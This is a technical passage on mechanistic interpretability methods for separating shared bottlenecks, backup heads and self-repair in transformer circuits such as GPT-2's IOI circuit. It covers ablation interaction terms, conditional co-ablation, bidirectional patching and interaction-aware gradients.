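The size of an interaction term is weak evidence of its cause, since a term of +1 can come from a chain, a threshold or a cutoff in the score. Other evidence can narrow the cause down. If the term disappears when the researcher switches from probabilities to logits, the conversion to probabilities is enough to explain it. If a component helps in one context and hurts in another on the same prompt, no increasing rescaling of the score can make the effects additive, so the cause lies deeper in the network.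 If strong terms appear only between particular groups of components, and equally important components outside those groups have weak ones, a bottleneck specific to those groups is a reasonable hypothesis.

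## Experiments that separate a shared bottleneck from other causes

A strong interaction between two components is a reason to suspect a shared bottleneck, which a few more experiments can test. The table lists them roughly in order of increasing setup effort, from one that needs only saved results to one that needs a guess about where the bottleneck is. A and B are the two components, and a run means scoring one altered version of the network on the whole prompt set.

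| Experiment | New runs for one pair | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Another score | None, with saved logits | A curve or cutoff in the score |
| Another replacement value | 3 | An effect of the inserted value |
| Matched partners in place of B | 2 per partner | A reaction to damage in general |
| Frozen normalization | 3 | Rescaling by LayerNorm |
| A ablated, B held at its intact output | 1 | B's dependence on A |
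| Suspected bottleneck held at its intact value | 3 | Effects that go around the bottleneck |

### Other scores, replacements and partners

If an interaction term measured in probabilities disappears when measured in logits, the conversion from logits to probabilities is enough to explain it. If the term keeps its sign in logits, some step inside the network is nonlinear for this pair, though that step may only be the final LayerNorm.

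If an interaction term changes sign when the researcher uses a different replacement value, it depends on that choice and can't support a claim about wiring on its own. When Gong and colleagues used random replacements, they drew one value per head and kept it in all the runs they compared. Otherwise, differences between draws could look like an interaction.

The next check is whether A interacts with B in particular or reacts to any damage. The researcher keeps A and replaces B with other components at about the same depth and with about the same single effect. If A's interaction terms with these components are as large as its term with B, the interaction is not specific to B. The single effects need to match because, under a common curve, a partner that contributes twice as much has roughly twice the interaction term. When comparing sets, the number of components should match too.

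### Freezing the normalization

For a head in the last layer of a model with parallel blocks, Rushing and Nanda derive how much LayerNorm's rescaling offsets an ablation. If LayerNorm divides by s before the ablation and s′ after it, then

change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) × original logit + (s/s′) × change in the head's direct contribution.

Suppose the right answer's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and ablating the head makes s/s′ equal to 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The network seems to recover more than half of the lost contribution, although no later component has compensated for it.

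To remove this effect, a researcher stores every LayerNorm's divisor during the intact run and reuses it in the other three runs. Gong and colleagues first checked their code by replaying the stored values in an otherwise intact network, which reproduced the original logits to within 0.001. If the interaction term disappears when the divisors are frozen, the two components interact when the network runs normally, but neither replaces the other. Rushing and Nanda suggest either freezing LayerNorm or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream the most. Zero-ablating one last-layer head of Pythia-160M sometimes raised the right answer's logit even where the head had been helping.

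### Holding one component at its intact output

If A is in an earlier layer than B, the researcher can ablate A but give B the input it had in the intact network. Since B's output depends only on its input, this is equivalent to restoring B's intact output. The score recovers in a chain, where B processes only A's output. It stays at zero in a threshold network, where a third component needs the outputs of both A and B, because ablating A did not change B's output.

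This one run also splits the interaction term exactly. Let v* be the score with A ablated and B held at its intact output. Then

interaction term = [v* − v(N without A)] + [v(N) − v* − v(N without B) + v(N without A and B)],

since the two v* terms cancel. The first bracket is the part that arises because B responds to the loss of A. The second is the usual four-score formula with B unable to respond, so it measures how later steps, or the score itself, combine the two outputs.

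| Wiring | Interaction term | Score without A | v* | B's response | How outputs combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | +1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| Threshold | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Dormant backup | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Two active copies | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The dormant backup outputs nothing until A is missing. The two active copies always send the same signal, and a later component needs only one of them. Ordinary ablations give both arrangements identical scores, so no interaction index can distinguish them, but v* does.

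Two additive effects with a cutoff in the score give the same result as the threshold, so it helps to change the score first. B can also respond to A through intermediate components, so a large first bracket doesn't prove a direct connection. Path patching, which changes only what B receives from A, can test for a direct connection. If A and B are in the same layer, B can't respond to A, and the first bracket is zero by construction.

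### Holding the suspected bottleneck

In the last experiment, the researcher picks a possible bottleneck Z, such as one head's output or one direction in the residual stream, and holds it at its intact value in all four runs. If A and B affect the answer only through Z, all four scores equal v(N) and the interaction is zero.

Holding Z at its intact value removes the interaction for every pair of components if Z is late enough. The next-token logits depend only on the final residual stream at the last position, so holding that stream at its intact value gives the intact score whatever the researcher ablates. Holding the whole residual stream at all positions has the same effect after any layer later than both components. The experiment is informative only if Z is a small part of what passes through the network at that depth.

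The test therefore needs control pairs that interact about as strongly as A and B, but by a route that isn't expected to include Z. Holding Z fixed should leave their interaction in place. The controls must also come before Z in the network. Holding Z fixed can't affect an ablation in a later layer, so an interaction that survived there would be uninformative. Random directions or other heads at the same depth can serve as controls for Z itself.

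Holding Z fixed also removes the interaction if only A acts through Z, because ablating A then does nothing, and a component with no effect can't interact with another. For a complementary pair, the researcher should therefore check that holding Z also removes B's single effect. A redundant pair may have no single effects, so the researcher can instead ablate A, hold Z at the resulting value, and ablate B as well. If B acts only through Z, the score won't change further.

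Even when both effects pass through Z, the interaction may arise after Z. The researcher can check this by recording Z in the four ordinary runs and putting its values into the four-score formula. If the result is zero, the effects of A and B add at Z, so the nonlinear step comes later.

In the IOI circuit, the combined output of the four S-inhibition heads would be a natural choice for Z. Heads 3.0 and 5.5 would be a good pair to test because both carry information about the repeated name. Neither Gong and colleagues nor Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran this experiment on a pair of heads, so the evidence for a specific bottleneck in this circuit is still indirect.

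### Self-repair

Much of the interest in backups comes from earlier work on self-repair. Wang and colleagues saw it in the IOI circuit, and McGrath and colleagues saw it in whole layers on a single dataset of facts. Rushing and Nanda then extended the work to single heads on ordinary training text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to that logit. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

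Repair was usually partial and varied a lot from token to token. On some tokens, ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. This variation makes a single average hard to interpret and is a good reason to examine interaction terms prompt by prompt.

Some self-repair happens without another component replacing the ablated one. Suppose component P adds 1 to a logit and a later component E erases 0.7 of that. Ablating P leaves E with nothing to erase, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The interaction term is 0.3 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −0.7, so the pair looks redundant. Holding E at its intact output doesn't distinguish this case from a dormant backup, because both E and a backup change their output when P is ablated.

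Ablating E both with and without P distinguishes the two cases. If E is a backup, ablating it does little damage while P is intact and more once P is gone. If E is an eraser, ablating it raises the score while P is intact and has no effect once P is gone.

Rushing and Nanda traced part of this erasure to small sets of neurons. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one head made up for at least 10% of the head's contribution in over 40% of cases. But different neurons compensated on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of tokens, so a few prompts are not enough to identify one neuron as the bottleneck.

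### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues search for backups by measuring how components' effects grow. The researcher supplies a set P of components already known to matter, such as the three IOI name movers. The method, conditional co-ablation, then ranks every other component u by

size of u's effect with P ablated − size of u's effect with P intact.

An effect here is the change in the logits of all possible next tokens, so measuring it doesn't require the right answer. Gong and colleagues define its size as the variance of that change across tokens, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. A change that raises every logit equally has size zero, and changes to very unlikely tokens add little to the size.

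The change in u's effect is an exact sum of interaction terms. For any single score, u's effect with P ablated is the joint damage from ablating P and u, minus the joint damage from ablating P. Writing both with the joint-damage theorem, every term that doesn't involve u cancels. For name movers a, b and c, this leaves

effect of u with P ablated = single effect of u − [I(u,a) + I(u,b) + I(u,c)] + [I(u,a,b) + I(u,a,c) + I(u,b,c)] − I(u,a,b,c).

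Gong and colleagues apply the same identity to each logit. The measurement gives only the total of the seven interaction terms. If we treat P as one component, this total is the negative of the interaction term between u and P.

The ranking compares the sizes of effects and ignores their signs, so a head whose effect went from −1 to +1 would show no growth, despite an interaction term of −2. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure a sign change in the effect of head 11.2, one of the IOI backups, on the logit difference.

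Each candidate is ablated in two runs, one with P intact and one with P also ablated, and all candidates share one run that ablates only P. For 141 candidates, that makes 283 runs beyond the intact one. Pairing every candidate with each name mover separately would take 567 runs and miss the higher-order terms. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of candidates and doesn't depend on the size of P. With 48 prompts on one GPU, scoring took about 6 seconds for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

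### How well it finds the IOI backups

The measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Size of single effect | 0.603 |
| Best standard attribution score from the intact model (AtP*, based on gradients) | 0.665 |
| Size of effect after ablating the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth after ablating the name movers | 0.941 |
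| The same growth, with LayerNorm's divisors frozen | 0.983 |
| Growth after ablating matched wrong sets instead | 0.40 |

Looking at the damaged model alone isn't enough, because heads that were already important also rank highly there. Subtracting the intact effect removes them.

The matched wrong sets rule out general damage as the explanation, and greater damage does not by itself produce a high AUC. Ablating the S-inhibition heads lowers the logit difference by 1.31, compared with 0.28 for the name movers, but gives an AUC of only 0.69. Ablating the induction heads lowers the logit difference by 1.34 and gives an AUC of 0.36.

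The ranking has an AUC of 0.941, but only four of its top eight heads are documented backups. All eight documented backups are in the last three layers, although the AUC is still 0.909 when only heads in those layers are ranked. The AUC was 0.961 to 0.974 when the replacement values were instead mean, resampled or random Gaussian outputs.

Simpler rankings that involve no ablation do about as well. Ranking heads by how closely their activity follows the name movers' gives 0.93, and ranking them by how strongly they attend to "Mary" gives 0.96. Finding the labelled heads is therefore weak evidence that they take over.

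Gong and colleagues ran a better test of that by ablating the name movers while holding the eight backups at their intact outputs. The logit difference fell by another 0.57. This is the held-output experiment with the name movers and the backups in place of A and B.

The two groups' joint damage of 1.30, against a predicted 0.67, corresponds to an interaction term of −0.72. Splitting this term as above gives about −0.57 for the backups' response and −0.15 for the way the outputs combine. The split is approximate because the researchers froze the backups only at the last position, but it suggests that most of this redundancy comes from backups changing their output rather than from two copies of the signal that were already there.

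Freezing heads other than backups can also cause a large loss, so freezing experiments need matched controls as much as ablations do. Freezing the top eight heads from AtP*, none of which is a documented backup, lowered the logit difference by 1.36. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

Rushing and Nanda offer some evidence about what the name movers and their backups share. When they copied the residual stream that the name movers receive into the backups' input, the backups began to copy the name. They suggest that both groups respond to the same signal, which the name movers normally remove after copying the name. That signal would be a shared input, more specific than the output both groups write to. But copying the stream also removes everything the layers in between have added, so the experiment doesn't isolate the signal.

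Outside IOI, the evidence for conditional co-ablation is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared its ranking of heads with the loss from freezing each head, for four kinds of head, each with three prompt formats. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12.

They also used the method to find extra heads that help copy repeated tokens in eight other models. Ablating these heads along with the main induction heads always did more damage than ablating random heads in their place. However, ranking heads by their single effects did better on three of the eight models, and AtP* had a slightly higher average across model families. So far, the method has clearly outperformed standard attribution scores only on IOI.

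### Three backups that barely interact

Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements seem to conflict with this. Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 are documented backups that behave like name movers, yet their interaction terms with the name movers are at most 0.02 in magnitude. A difference in ablation method is the obvious possible explanation. Gong and colleagues mostly replaced head outputs with zeros, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a matched prompt containing three unrelated names.

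Nobody has shown that this explains the difference. Neither paper compares the two replacements head by head, and none of Gong and colleagues' alternatives came from matched prompts. Three other explanations don't depend on the replacement.

- The label doesn't require an interaction. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups because their effects exceeded a threshold after the name movers were gone. A head with the same moderate effect before and after would qualify. Head 9.0 can't even respond to the name movers, since two of them are in its own layer and the third is in the next one.
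- The two papers measure different things. Less than 1% of the size of each backup's effect, as Gong and colleagues define size, lies along the difference between the two names' logits. A head's effect on the rest of the output could grow without any interaction in the logit difference.
- An AUC describes a ranking, not the size of an interaction. A value of 0.941 over eight backups means that any three of them must, on average, outrank at least 84% of the other heads. If most heads barely react, a very small growth is enough for that.

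Measuring the three heads under both replacements, alone and together with the name movers, would take 15 runs. Computing both scores from those runs would show whether the replacement or the score is responsible.

These heads seem to depend on something else in the model. Restoring head 10.10 in a corrupted run adds 0.481 to the logit difference, but corrupting it in a clean run removes only 0.113. The heads that make up for its loss must be outside the name-mover group, and a single-head measurement can't identify them.

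### Patching in both directions

Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains why the direction of patching matters. If a component needs both of its inputs (an AND gate), corrupting either one in a clean run has an effect, but restoring only one in a corrupted run has none. If one input is enough (an OR gate), the pattern reverses.

Chen and colleagues built their search for AND, OR and ADDER gates on this contrast. Their method requires both searches, which roughly doubles the work but avoids testing every combination. They recommend keeping an equal number of connections from each search to align the two.

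Their approach addresses a weakness in greedy circuit searches, which keep only one of two interchangeable inputs, depending on the search order. Using both directions made the circuits more consistent across random seeds, but the circuits on their own reproduced the model's behaviour no better than before.

To check the gates on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, Chen and colleagues removed one or two connections into the same component. In AND gates, removing two changed the output about as much as removing one. In OR gates, removing one had little effect. In ADDER gates, removing two had a clearly larger effect than removing one.

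They measured the change with KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions and grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. Two equal, additive effects therefore produce about four times the divergence of one, so an interaction term computed from these numbers would be non-zero even for a perfect ADDER gate.

The recovered gates match the IOI circuit fairly well. AND gates mostly combine heads with different roles. For example, induction heads need input from both duplicate-token and previous-token heads. OR gates mostly combine heads with the same role, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. But how common each gate is depends on the search method. A greedy search found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while a method that learns which connections to keep found mostly ADDERs.

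Two later papers, *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) and *CLUE* (2025), reuse the separation. *CLUE*, which presents a method for making a model forget chosen information, then simplifies ADDER gates to OR gates in the circuit to be disabled and to AND gates in the circuit to be kept. This may make it easier to choose what to edit, but it discards the difference between additive and interacting components.

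### Gradients that allow for interactions

Gradient methods estimate the effects of many components at once, but a gradient measures one small change with everything else intact, so it misses components that would take over if another were removed. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) identifies a source of redundancy inside a single attention head. Attention weights must sum to 1, so reducing the weight on one position increases the weight on others.

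Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions that hold the values 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 1. Blocking either of the first two positions moves all the weight to the other one and leaves the output at 1, but blocking both reduces it to 0. A backup pair would produce the same scores and the same interaction term of −1.

The gradient disappears for the same reason. Let a_j be the attention score for position j before the weights are computed, s_j the resulting weight, and g_j the amount the logit z would change per unit of that weight. Then

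∂z/∂a_j = s_j Σ s_k (g_j − g_k), summed over the other positions k.

If all the positions with substantial weight hold the same information, their g values are equal and the gradient is close to zero, even though the model depends on them together.

Edin and colleagues make three changes to the backward pass:

- They recompute the attention weights as if attention were spread more evenly, which brings in positions with different information and keeps the gradient from vanishing.
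- They treat LayerNorm's divisor as a constant.
- They halve the gradient wherever two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied. With an input of 3 and weights of 4 and 5, the product is 12 × 15 = 180. The plain gradient predicts that setting the input to zero will remove 360, and halving it gives the correct 180.

The resulting method set a new best result on the circuit-localization part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It gives each connection a single corrected importance value. This can reveal a connection that ordinary gradients miss, but it doesn't show which other connections it interacts with.

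Gong and colleagues tried another gradient-based method that keeps the partner explicit by computing AtP* before and after ablating the name movers, then ranking heads by the difference. This gave an AUC of 0.938, compared with 0.941 from full ablations, and took about 12 forward and 12 backward passes per condition instead of 141 ablations. Unlike conditional co-ablation, it requires the researcher to specify the right and wrong answers in advance.
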